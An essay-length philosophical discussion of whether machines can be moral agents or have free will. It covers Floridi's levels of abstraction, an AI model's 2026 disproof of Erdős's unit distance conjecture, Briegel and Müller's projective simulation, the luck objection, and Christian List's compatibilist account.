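Some people object that a machine cannot be a moral agent because it isn't free. Floridi replies that artificial agents are "already free in the sense of being non-deterministic systems". He calls this uncontroversial and thinks it lets him avoid the debate about determinism. He adds that they satisfy the usual practical counterfactual: they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. He says they could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive.

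By his own method, though, "non-deterministic" needs a level. A program that uses a pseudo-random generator is non-deterministic only to someone who lacks the seed, so anyone who thinks freedom requires an open future will not accept that it is already free. (The philosopher Christian List has used levels in a much fuller defence of free will.)

The first half of the counterfactual doesn't need non-determinism. A chess program that always plays its top-rated move would have moved its rook if it had rated the rook move highest. The second half is harder to defend. Learning explains how a different history would have led to a different choice, but not how the same machine, with the same history and the same input, had more than one choice open to it. In MENACE, only the random draw leaves more than one choice open, and Michie put the draw there himself. In his sentence, Floridi treats learning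 and chance as if they gave a machine the same kind of freedom.

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi accepts that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, but he thinks a program can still be a moral agent because he separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for the good or bad things it is the source of. To be responsible for them, it must also have the right mental states, such as intending the result.

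A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost walker is the source of something good, though the dog treats the search as a game. Oedipus tried not to kill his father, then killed him without knowing who he was, so Floridi calls him accountable but not responsible. A program that does harm is in a similar position. We don't punish it, but we can modify, disconnect or delete it.

Floridi does not also require mental states for moral agency, because we can't observe them directly. He wants to identify moral agents from what anyone can see and to consider what they meant later, when we decide about praise and blame. He also has a practical reason, which is that large teams write software, often from components that other people made, and maintain it for years, so it can be impossible to trace what it did to one person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias calls a related problem the responsibility gap.

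Floridi does not use "responsible" and "accountable" consistently. He says that nobody can be responsible without being accountable, but also that the parents of an adult murderer may be responsible for his behaviour although they are not accountable for it. Perhaps he means that the parents answer for the upbringing and the son for the murder.

A larger problem is that accountability in this sense requires so little that even a dog or an email filter can have it. In ordinary English, calling someone accountable implies that they can be asked to explain what they did. Johnson, who thinks computers can cause harm but cannot intend it, could accept that they are accountable in Floridi's sense without changing her mind about anything else.

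The standards also come from people. Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally good if its actions stay within a threshold. For an email filter, the threshold might be a maximum percentage of messages wrongly blocked or let through. The filter can learn to meet this standard, but people decide what percentage is tolerable.

### The designer's view

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They compare what a user sees with what a designer sees, and ask whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it.

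They picture the program as following a table, which may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. They argue that if the program cannot modify its table, the designer can see a difference from human beings that the user cannot. Such a program is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They hold that the designer of a program with a fully modifiable table and its own kind of learning and intentionality keeps a strong moral responsibility, even if the program meets every condition that Floridi and Sanders set.

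Floridi agrees that calling a machine a moral agent does not relieve its creator of responsibility, but he doubts that the designer's view can show that a machine isn't a moral agent. If being able to trace behaviour to something else at some level always ruled out moral agency, he says, we might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that there are no moral agents, human or otherwise.

This reply works against the idea that explaining a mechanism removes the agent. If opening MENACE's boxes shows that its learning is only bookkeeping, a good enough brain scanner might show the same of a child learning chess. The reply is weaker against an argument about designers, because a brain scan would reveal causes but no one who had planned them. For Grodzinsky and colleagues that difference matters, and it is a good reason to keep holding designers responsible. But a designer who looks at a trained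 network sees billions of numbers that no one chose individually, so the designer's view, though always available, does not always include a plan for what the machine went on to do.

### Is the choice of level arbitrary?

Even if MENACE is an agent at one level and not at another, Floridi argues that people cannot create or abolish an agent just by choosing what to look at. He says they always choose a level for a reason, and that the reason needs justifying. For moral agency, he starts from a level at which humans qualify, because any acceptable account must include them.

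That rules out some levels but leaves many others. Floridi then suggests that the right level for a piece of software depends on access. Early users could read a program's code, so a level that includes the code suited them. Most users of commercial software cannot, so a level that hides the code suits them better, and at that level the program may be an agent. But then a company could turn an agent into a non-agent by publishing the code, without changing how the program behaves. The Lovelace Test had the same weakness, since its result depended on what the designers could explain. Although people's access to a machine is a good guide to how they should deal with it, it does not reliably show whether the machine's behaviour is its own.

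Another objection is that the criteria count trivial systems as agents. One of Floridi's own examples is SmartPaint, a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. An observer who measures only the electrical changes would classify the paint as autonomous but not interactive or adaptable. An observer who also records the vibrations would classify it as an agent, but one who knows how it works would not.

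Floridi could reply that not every agent is a moral agent, but paint that warns engineers about a failing bridge can save lives, so it seems to pass the test for moral agency too. He could also accept the result. Floridi and Sanders openly acknowledge that a drawback of their approach is a larger class of moral agents, and counting the paint does no harm if nobody intends to blame it. However, the more such things their definition includes, the less we can learn from it about autonomy in the sense that Johnson denies to machines. To give a machine that kind of autonomy, learning would have to produce something that paint and matchboxes lack.

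### A proof that nobody knew

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a geometry question that had been open since 1946. Its proof is a much better example of output that nobody could have specified than a move in noughts and crosses.

The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart if there are $n$ points in a plane. Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a simple square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by using a distance that occurs on the grid in many directions. A step of 1 across and 8 up, for instance, is as long as a step of 4 across and 7 up, because 1 + 64 and 16 + 49 both equal 65. Allowing for left and right, up and down, and swapped coordinates, a point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ makes the distance 1. With larger numbers in place of 65, this gives about

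$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that it does so for every possible arrangement.

The model proved him wrong by showing that for infinitely many values of $n$ there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above 0. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

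Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version, with comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Arul Shankar, explains how the proof differs from Erdős's construction. Erdős used a grid whose points correspond to a number system called the Gaussian integers, and he kept that system while using more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Each system gives a regular lattice of points in many dimensions, and the proof projects part of that lattice onto the plane. The software presented in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has since translated the argument into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version relies on only two older theorems that it doesn't prove again.

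OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. Staff tested it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, writes that no human intervened once the model had the problem, though people later used AI to improve the presentation.

Lovelace did not expect the Analytical Engine to anticipate mathematical truths, but this model found one that no one knew and most experts disbelieved. When a machine computes the hundredth Bernoulli number, people have given it a method they know will work, but OpenAI had no method for settling Erdős's problem. The company could "order" the proof only in the sense of asking for it, as a professor might ask a gifted student, and people would still credit the student with originating the proof.

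Alon and colleagues consider it new to let the number systems grow without limit, so the model seems to have done more than recombine published ideas. They do trace much of the argument to earlier work, and Melanie Matchett Wood complains that the model's paper failed to cite some of it properly. Two of the group explain why people had missed the idea of growing systems. Sawin points out that every fixed number system gives the same bound that Erdős had, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample himself, did think of growing systems but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts are hard to think through and often fail.

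Wood believes that a suitable group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's, though without the proof they would have had no reason to try. Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed only a few hints, the first being to look for a counterexample. Both are judging how difficult the discovery was, but even an easy discovery would belong to whoever made it.

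Other researchers later gave the problem to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a system of many cooperating agents with no internet access. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the system reached the same central idea after 15 rounds of exploration. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. It also suggests that the published mathematics contained enough to lead different models to the same idea, as also happens with human mathematicians.

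The case for autonomy is weaker. The model found its own route, and Shankar reports that most of its reasoning went into building a counterexample, contrary to the usual opinion. He attributes this to a mix of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. If the model had such a predisposition, it probably came from training, and nobody planned it for this problem. But people chose the problem and decided it was worth solving. Similarly, Nyholm's child who rakes leaves because a parent said so would still be raking for the parent even if the child invented a better way to rake.

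Solving a teacher's problem does not, however, make a student less autonomous. We assume that the student could have refused, lost interest, or cared about the answer for their own reasons. A correct proof is no evidence that the model could have done any of these things.

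## The view that chance inside the agent can make its actions its own

A machine that has learned may still be able to do only one thing in a given situation. A physically random element would make more than one action possible. Some physicists and philosophers think chance can therefore help make an action the agent's own, as long as it operates in the right part of the agent.

### Turing's die and his supply of radium

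In 1950 Turing described a computer "with a random element", whose instructions could include throwing a die, or running an electronic equivalent, and storing the result. People sometimes said that such a machine had free will, but Turing would not use the phrase himself. He pointed out that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, since one that based its choices on the digits of π, which are fixed but have no visible pattern, would look much the same.

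Turing said more about free will in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He observed that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet the behaviour of a programmed computer is completely determined. He suggested that our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that we may really have free will but our behaviour gives no sign of it. In the second case, even a perfect imitation of a person would be "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities. Either way, a machine that imitates a brain has to appear to have free will, and he suggested that a roulette wheel or a supply of radium could produce this appearance. He added that neither was necessary, because it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to people who don't know how it works.

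Turing therefore thought that the random element could supply only the appearance of free will. He did think that a machine could originate something, because people can give it orders without knowing what will follow, but this reason applies equally to a machine with no randomness.

### The agency dilemma

The physicist Hans Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller think chance can do more than Turing allowed. They begin with a dilemma that applies to agents of every kind, including a cat that pushes a book off a table. The cat's body was involved in the book's fall, but the question is whether the fall was the cat's doing.

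If the world is deterministic, events long before the cat was born settled that the book would fall, so the cat made no difference. If instead the situation just before the fall left two outcomes possible, nothing about the cat settled which one would happen. The fall was then a matter of chance, and again the cat made no difference. Since the world either is deterministic or isn't, it seems that nothing is ever an agent's doing.

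The deterministic half of the dilemma depends on the consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen made famous. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world in the remote past. We have no say in the laws or in what happened before we were born, so we have no say in what follows from them, including our present acts.

To get from the past to the present, the argument relies on the principle that if nobody has a choice about one fact, and nobody has a choice about whether that fact leads to another, then nobody has a choice about the other. This is plausible in ordinary cases. If nobody could have stopped a flood or kept it from destroying a bridge, then nobody could have saved the bridge. Compatibilists either reject the principle or deny that free action requires this sort of choice. Briegel and Müller have not seen a reply that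 convinces them, so they concentrate on the other half of the dilemma.

### Replaying the same decision

Van Inwagen also gave the best-known argument that undetermined acts are mere chance. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and the past and the laws of nature do not settle what she will do. She lies. God then returns the universe to its exact state shortly before her decision and lets events run again. He does this $n$ times, and Alice lies in $n^+$ of the replays.

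Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, illustrates the argument with a case in which Alice lies in 35 of 100 replays, 326 of 1,000 and 3,076 of 10,000. The proportion of lies seems to be settling at about 0.3. Anyone watching would conclude that Alice has a 30% chance of lying in the next replay, and that she had the same chance on the original occasion. Her character, her reasons and everything she had thought up to that point were the same every time, so whether she lied begins to look like the toss of a weighted coin.

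As Shabo explains in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, van Inwagen still believes in free will and thinks the case against it must contain a mistake, though he cannot find it.

Buchak disputes the claim that the proportion of lies would settle down. The law of large numbers makes this almost certain only for events that have the same fixed probability on every trial, and whether Alice's lie has a fixed probability is what is in dispute. Nothing in the story prevents her from lying in the first replay, telling the truth in the next 9, lying in the next 90 and telling the truth in the next 900. The proportion of lies would then be 10% after 10 replays, 91% after 100 and 9% after 1,000, and it would never settle if the pattern continued. So a libertarian can say that a free act has no definite probability until the agent performs it.

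This may help with people, but not with a machine that samples. If a language model gives one word a probability of 73% and a physical process makes the draw, the share of replays that produce that word will settle at 73%, because engineers built the machine that way. Philip Goff thinks that fixed odds are as bad for freedom as determinism. In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* he imagines that physics gives a 90% chance that he will water his dragon tree. If watering it were up to him, he argues, physics could not fix how likely he was to do it.

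Anyone who defends a machine of this kind has to accept that its probabilities are fixed and explain why they leave room for an agent. Briegel and Müller try to do this.

### How projective simulation works

In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, Briegel (2018) writes that "random action is not the same as free action". He thinks a machine that follows a random program is still a slave to that program, just like a machine that follows a deterministic one. But he also thinks the effect of randomness depends on where it occurs. Random movement through an agent's memories before it acts could suggest new things to do, whereas random limb movements would only make the agent erratic.

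Briegel compares animals with different kinds of memory. A roundworm's memory only adjusts its reflexes. An animal with a more complex memory can recall something without acting on it at once, so its behavior depends less on its immediate surroundings, but its past still determines what it will do. Briegel suggests that random variation in recall would make its behavior depend less on its past as well.

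He and Gemma De las Cuevas turned this idea into a design for learning machines, called projective simulation. The machine's memory is a network of "clips", which are fragments of remembered experience, like a few seconds of film. It works like this:

1. The machine perceives something, and this percept excites a clip that matches it.
2. The excitation jumps at random to a connected clip. The probability of jumping from clip $i$ to clip $j$ is $p_{ij}$.
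3. The jumps continue until the excitation reaches a clip that triggers an action.
4. If the action brings a reward, the machine strengthens every connection on the path that led to it.

In the fuller version of the model, the machine also creates new clips at random by combining or varying old ones. These can represent things that never happened to it, but they trigger actions just as real memories do.

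A small invented example shows how the probabilities change. A delivery robot sees a closed door. Its "door" clip connects to two memories, one of a gate that it pushed open and one of a lift that it waited for. The gate clip connects to the action of pushing and also to the lift clip. The lift clip leads only to waiting. Each connection has a weight $w$, which starts at 1, and the probability of a jump is its share of the total weight leaving that clip:

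$$p_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}$$

The robot pushes the door only if the excitation goes from door to gate and from gate to push. At first the chance of this is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. Suppose the robot pushes the door, the door opens, and the reward adds 2 to the weight of each connection on the path.

| | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Door to gate | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Door to lift | 1/2 | 1/4 |
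| Gate to push | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Gate to lift | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Lift to wait | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance that the robot pushes** | **1/4 (25%)** | **9/16 (56%)** |
| **Chance that the robot waits** | **3/4 (75%)** | **7/16 (44%)** |

Now suppose the robot varies its memory of the lift and creates a clip in which it presses a button instead of waiting. If the lift clip connects to this new clip with a weight of 1, half the excitation that used to end in waiting ends in pressing. The robot still pushes the door 56% of the time, but now waits 22% of the time and looks for a button to press the other 22%. It has never seen a door with a button. If it finds a button and pressing it opens the door, the reward will strengthen a path that began as a random variation.

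MENACE, the matchbox machine, also turned rewards into probabilities, but each of its boxes linked a position directly to a move. Projective simulation adds memories between input and action, and a way to create new ones.

### Three replies to the replay argument

Before the robot had made the new clip, it would have pushed in about 56% of replays if God had replayed its next encounter with the door. Briegel and Müller accept that we can calculate such a figure for a simple agent, but they still think the push is the robot's doing. They do not mean that the robot is conscious or deserves praise. In *A stochastic process model for free agency under indeterminism* (Müller and Briegel, 2018), they distinguish free agency, which they think many animals have, from free will, which they regard as specifically human.

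They reply first that the probabilities belong to the agent because they come from its history. The 56% is there because the robot once pushed a door and it opened. A robot with a different past would have different odds, and this robot's next action will change its odds again.

The robot's history explains where the odds came from, and so why it pushes more often than it used to. It doesn't explain why the robot pushed this time instead of waiting, because every replay begins with the same history and the same odds, and in some of them the robot waits. MENACE's bead counts record its history just as accurately, so anyone who accepts the reply should also accept that MENACE's moves are its own.

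Briegel and Müller think an explanation need not rule out the alternatives. If I like both vanilla and chocolate ice cream and take vanilla, I took it because I like vanilla, even if nothing explains why I did not take chocolate. That seems right, and it shows that an undetermined choice can still make sense. But it does not show that the chooser settled which flavour to take, which is what the replay argument puts in doubt.

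Briegel and Müller next reply that the excitation passes through one memory after another, each with a place in the robot's history. The robot never calculates 9/16 and then makes a draw, as if tossing a coin. They agree that there would be something suspicious about crediting an agent with the result of a single coin toss, but they think the replay argument makes every undetermined action look like a coin toss by leaving out what happens inside the agent.

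Philosophers have debated a similar idea about human decisions. Storrs McCall and E. J. Lowe proposed that a decision is an indeterministic process, not an event or a series of events, and is therefore not a matter of luck. Levy replied in *Bad luck once again* that the luck objection applies equally to a process. He says that when Jane has to choose between Hawaii and Colorado and has reasons for both, her reasons cannot fully settle the choice and luck must settle the rest. In *Determinists Have Run Out of Luck*, McCall and Lowe (2008) object that he seems to count a reason as decisive only if it is causally sufficient for the choice. By that standard, no undetermined choice could have a decisive reason, whatever went on in the person's mind.

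The number of steps cannot matter by itself, since ten coin tosses are no more up to anyone than one. Their structure might matter, because at each step the robot's memory makes some jumps likely and others impossible, so the final action usually suits the situation. But that fit is due to the memory, and chance determines only what the memory leaves open.

The remaining reply is that real agents are open to their surroundings. In one replay a cosmic ray might hit the robot and change its probabilities, so there may be no definite figure for how often it would push unless we also describe the whole universe. Van Inwagen's story already meets this condition, because God restores the whole universe. A cosmic ray that altered the robot's memory would also hardly be an example of the robot making a difference. Briegel and Müller say they do not want to rely on this reply alone. Their earlier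 paper, *Stochastic libertarianism* (Müller and Briegel, 2014), criticized the replay argument for neglecting the timing of events within a decision.

### If the randomness is only pseudo-random

Briegel and Müller concede that an agent with a pseudo-random generator would behave much like theirs in most situations. A simulation of their model on an ordinary computer uses such a generator. They wonder what test could tell the two kinds of agent apart, which recalls Turing's machine that uses the digits of π.

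This concession is a bigger problem for them than they admit. Suppose two robots have the same memories, but one gets its random numbers from radioactive decay and the other from a seeded generator. If the seeded robot's actions are its own, an open future is not necessary, because the seed and the program had already fixed every jump. If they are not its own, the two robots differ in agency only because of where their numbers come from, which neither robot can detect.

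Briegel and Müller suggest that there might be agency in a deterministic world if agents had reliable sources of apparent randomness, but they also say that they can make no sense of agency if everything is determined. The consequence argument, which they find convincing, supports the second view, because a robot has no more control over a seed that someone set before the robot was switched on than we have over the remote past.

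They could give up the consequence argument. They already say that knowing about the generator would not help us understand what the robot does, because its behaviour makes sense at the level of the random walk through its memories. That is reasonable, but compatibilists say much the same about people in a deterministic world. Without the consequence argument, their case would mainly be that an agent which can replay and recombine its past has more claim to its actions than one that merely reacts.

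### Sanchis's agent, which changes its mind at random

In projective simulation, chance operates while the agent is deciding. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) puts chance after the decision. Sanchis calls a choice predictable if the same inputs always lead to it. His agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another choice at random.

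His example is an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives if it is raining, cycles if it is grey but dry, and walks in good weather. On a sunny day, it chooses to walk. But "influences" that the agent may know nothing about, such as a change of mood, may then trigger a switch. If they do, the agent picks at random between driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is.

Sanchis gives no probabilities. Suppose the switch operates on one sunny day in five and the four options are equally likely. The agent will then walk on 85% of sunny days, which includes the 80% when the switch does not operate and the 5% when it does and the draw picks walking. It will drive, cycle and stay at home on 5% of sunny days each.

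Sanchis designed the model as an improvement on "two-stage" theories of free will, which go back to the philosopher and psychologist William James. In these theories, an agent first comes up with possible actions, perhaps partly at random, and then chooses among them without any further chance. Sanchis objects that a chess program would then count as free, since it also generates moves and picks the best. The program isn't free under his own model, but a programmer could easily change that by making it sometimes replace its best move with a random one. It would then play worse chess but have free will by Sanchis's definition.

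In the two-stage theories, chance affects what comes to mind, as when a person happens to remember a good restaurant, but the agent's reasons at least still determine which option it picks. Briegel says that projective simulation could be listed with these theories, although in its basic form the random walk leads directly to the action, with no separate step to compare the options. Sanchis makes the final choice itself depend on chance. He argues that without the random part the agent would be like an accounting program, and without the predictable part it would be merely erratic. He also considers the quality of the randomness secondary, so his account doesn't require physical chance. It is hard to see why an agent would have more control over a car journey it had drawn by lot than over the walk it had chosen, though what Sanchis describes may well resemble the feeling of changing one's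 mind for no reason.

### The luck objection

Philosophers call this worry the luck objection: an undetermined action is a matter of luck, and so is not free. Laura Ekstrom has replied that this confuses two meanings of "chance". An undetermined action is chancy in the sense that its probability was below 1, but not necessarily in the sense that it had no purpose. Only a lack of purpose would clearly rule out freedom.

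Shabo restates the objection without using the words "luck" or "chance". He imagines a machine, the Randomizer, that uses quantum events to light either a red lamp or a white one, with equal probability. Clara can turn the key, but which lamp lights is not up to her or anyone else. Turning the key also means accepting a bet on the red lamp, so she first has to decide whether to turn it.

Without Clara's knowledge, scientists have implanted a smaller randomizer in her brain. Half the time it activates, scrambling the signals involved in her deliberation and giving her an even chance of turning the key or not. When it fails, she decides by her own undetermined deliberation, which also happens to leave her with an even chance. Nobody would say that a scrambled decision was up to Clara. Shabo challenges libertarians to explain what makes her unscrambled decision different, when nothing before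 it settles which way it will go.

Clara's own reasons produced the even odds in the unscrambled case, while the device imposed them in the other. This difference is real, and Briegel and Müller make the same point about their agent's history. But Shabo is asking what happens once the odds are in place, and from then on the unscrambled decision seems no more up to Clara than the lamp is.

Even if libertarians could answer him, *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, an October 2025 commentary on the work of Henry Potter and the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, argues that an undetermined choice would not be worth having. For a choice to be mine, it must come from who I am, what I want and how I deliberated. Libertarians want me to have been able to choose otherwise with all of these unchanged. Suppose Alice cares about her friend, thinks that lying would betray him, and concludes after long thought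 that she should tell the truth. If she could still lie with nothing different in her beforehand, nothing in her mind would explain the lie. That ability would weaken her connection with the choice, and it would not make her more responsible than she would be in a deterministic world.

Unpredictable behaviour can be useful, but that is no reason to want an open future. An animal that flees in random directions is harder to catch, and Briegel and Müller think it probably relies on real randomness in nature instead of computing an imitation. But the animal benefits because its predator cannot predict it, and a predator that did not know the seed would find a pseudo-random animal just as hard to predict.

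### The libertarian answer

Potter and Mitchell think that the luck objection rests on a false view of the world. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025), they and the physicist George Ellis argue that the universe is not deterministic, so philosophers should stop taking determinism as their starting point. Supporters of the deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics would disagree. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) adds that even libertarians usually imagine a deterministic process that random events occasionally interrupt, a picture he calls "determinism-plus-randomness". This picture is open to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's complaint that he would feel less free if a quantum trigger in his brain might make him leap into the garden and eat a slug.

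Potter replies that there is little evidence that a single quantum event can sway a decision, and that brains are largely insensitive to whether one particular neuron fires. He proposes instead that physical states are always slightly indefinite. In a chaotic system, such as the weather or a brain, small differences grow, so the present state always leaves many futures open. On this view, an organism already has more possibilities than it can use, so it does not need an added source of chance to be free. Its problem is to bring about the possibility it wants. The details of the physics do not fully determine what happens, which Potter calls "causal slack", and the way the organism is organised can determine the rest. Potter and Mitchell therefore think that an action can be undetermined by earlier physical conditions and still be under the agent's control.

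*The Disutility of Indeterminism* argues that this counts against their view. If an organism gains control by constraining the indeterminism in its parts, then the constraint gives it control, and the indeterminism is an obstacle it has to overcome. Potter would say that without the indeterminism the organism would have nothing left to decide, because the microscopic details would already have determined what it does.

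Suppose that, by the time Alice acts, her values and deliberation have left her able only to tell the truth. Her choice is then not a matter of luck, and the consequence argument does not apply, since the remote past did not fix her choice. This is the most attractive version of the libertarian answer, but it moves the luck to an earlier stage, because undetermined events helped to make her the sort of person who would choose honesty. If her values and deliberation instead leave more than one choice open when she acts, Shabo can ask his question again about whatever settles which one she makes.

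McKenna (2025) argues that compatibilists, like libertarians, face the luck problem, and that their usual appeal to an agent's responsiveness to reasons is not enough to solve it. If the world is indeterministic, they also have to explain how people control actions that might not have happened.

Potter's answer is about living things and does not transfer easily to computers. Turing remarked in 1950 that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He added that digital computers are different because they go from one definite state to another, so small errors do not grow in this way. Cosmic rays sometimes change data in a computer's memory, but engineers treat this as a fault. When a chatbot samples with numbers from a physical source, the computer calculates the probabilities with as little noise as its makers can manage,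 and then a random event selects a word. Potter thinks libertarians have to abandon this combination of determinism and randomness if they want to answer the luck objection.

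## The view that determinism in the machinery does not matter

Libertarians such as Potter look for openness in the physical world, and they are unlikely to find it in a digital computer's step-by-step arithmetic. The philosopher Christian List thinks they are looking at the wrong level. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he argues that a machine could have free will even if its algorithms are deterministic and people can predict what it will do.

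List explains the mistake in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* by comparing choice to unemployment. Unemployment does not appear in quantum mechanics, but economists cannot explain what happens in an economy without it, and that is reason enough to believe it is real. List thinks the same is true of choice. He calls his position "compatibilist libertarianism" because he agrees with libertarians that a free agent must have real alternatives and with compatibilists that physical determinism does not take them away.

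### Three conditions

On List's account, an entity has free will if and only if:

1. it is an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
2. it has alternative possibilities, so that it could take more than one course of action;
3. it has causal control, meaning that those beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

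He thinks that courts already use something like this list. A judge treats a planned crime differently from harm someone causes while sleepwalking, but does not ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or had shaped his own character from birth.

List tests whether a machine meets the conditions by adapting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means explaining and predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Suppose one taxi driver takes List to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day. A physical account would have to follow countless nerve signals and engine parts, and it probably would not reveal what the journeys have in common. The intentional explanation is simply that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

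Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not what makes them able to.

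One reason to doubt that language models have beliefs is that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users. List replies that a system trained only to predict text may still develop internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. He agrees with the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

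List thinks the second condition follows from the first. When we explain an action by an agent's goals, we assume the agent weighed several options and chose one. An economist who explains why people bought tea assumes that they could have bought coffee. Investigators who ask why a self-driving car went through a junction usually want to know why it did so instead of stopping.

Some compatibilists say that a person could have done otherwise as long as they would have succeeded if they had tried. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), List objects that even someone whose obsession makes trying impossible meets this condition. He requires the alternative itself to be possible, which is much harder to reconcile with determinism.

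### When an intention makes the difference

The third condition depends on what counts as a cause. According to List, a mental state is the "difference-making cause" of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent had not been in that state, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, the agent would still have performed it.

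In List's example, he intends to vote yes in a committee and raises his arm. Without the intention he would have kept it down, and with the same intention in a slightly different situation he would still have raised it. The exact state of his brain fails the first test, because if a few nerve cells had fired differently, he would probably have had the same intention and raised his arm anyway.

The same reasoning works for a machine. Suppose a delivery robot goes round a hill because it registers that its battery is low. If it had registered a full battery, it would have gone over. Many different patterns of bits could record "low battery", and any of them would have sent the robot round. The best explanation of the detour is therefore that the robot registered a low battery, not that its memory held one exact pattern of bits. Engineers can check such an explanation by changing the robot's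 internal state and watching what it does.

A robot can pass this test even if its program is deterministic. The test is also easy to pass, since a thermostat's temperature reading makes a difference to the heating in the same way. Causal control can therefore show that an agent's goals are at work only if there is already good reason to think it has goals.

### Open at one level and settled at another

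Determinism is a problem for the second condition, because a machine seems to have no alternatives if its complete state allows only one next step. List answers that a system can be deterministic when we describe it in full detail and non-deterministic when we describe it more coarsely.

A hypothetical machine cycles through four states in a fixed order (1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1). An observer can see only a lamp, which shows A in states 1 and 2 and B in states 3 and 4.

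| State now | Next state | What the lamp shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A, then A |
| 2 | 3 | A, then B |
| 3 | 4 | B, then B |
| 4 | 1 | B, then A |

The machine is deterministic at the level of its four states but not at the level of the lamp, where A can lead to A or to B.

List thinks agents are like this. Many detailed states of a brain or a computer can amount to the same beliefs and goals in the same surroundings, just as many arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. Some of those detailed states may lead to one action and some to another. The agent's beliefs, goals and surroundings then leave both actions possible, even though each detailed state allows only one.

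An obvious objection to the lamp example is that the last two letters determine the next one. An observer who has just seen "A, A" knows that the machine went from state 1 to state 2, so B must come next. After "B, A" the machine must be in state 1, so the next letter will be A. The lamp repeats A, A, B, B for ever, and it looked open only because the observer ignored the letter before the current one.

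The objection matters because List has described possibility in two ways. In his paper on AI, what is possible for an agent depends on its present state at the coarse level. In 2011 he used a stricter standard, which required a possible future to be consistent with the whole history at that level. By that standard, the lamp's future is open only at the first observation.

A slightly more complicated system meets the stricter standard. Take a number $x$ from 0 up to but not including 1, double it, and drop any whole-number part:

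$$x \mapsto 2x \bmod 1.$$

Mathematicians call this the doubling map. The observer sees only the first binary digit of $x$, which is 0 if $x$ is below one half and 1 otherwise. Here are two starting points:

| Step | Starting from 0.30 | Digit seen | Starting from 0.32 | Digit seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |

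The first three observations are the same and the fourth is different. A longer record would not help the observer predict the next observation. Doubling a number shifts its binary digits one place to the left, so the observer reads the digits of the starting number one by one, and the first thousand digits do not determine the next. After $n$ observations, the starting number could lie anywhere in an interval of width $1/2^n$. The next observation is 0 for half of that interval and 1 for the other half.

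So a deterministic rule can leave the future open even relative to a complete record of the past, provided that the record is coarse. This answers the objection, though the example needs numbers with infinitely many digits, which no computer can store. If a computer has $n$ possible states and receives no input, anyone who knows its program can predict all later observations after making at most $n$ of them. For a toy random number generator with 16 states, that takes at most 16 observations. For a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory, $n$ is about $10^{301}$, so the guarantee has no practical use. Strictly, though, the future of an isolated digital computer cannot stay open for ever in the sense List used in 2011.

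### Is this only ignorance?

A critic will say that the doubling map isn't open, because the exact value of $x$ settles the next digit and the observer just doesn't know that value. List has three replies.

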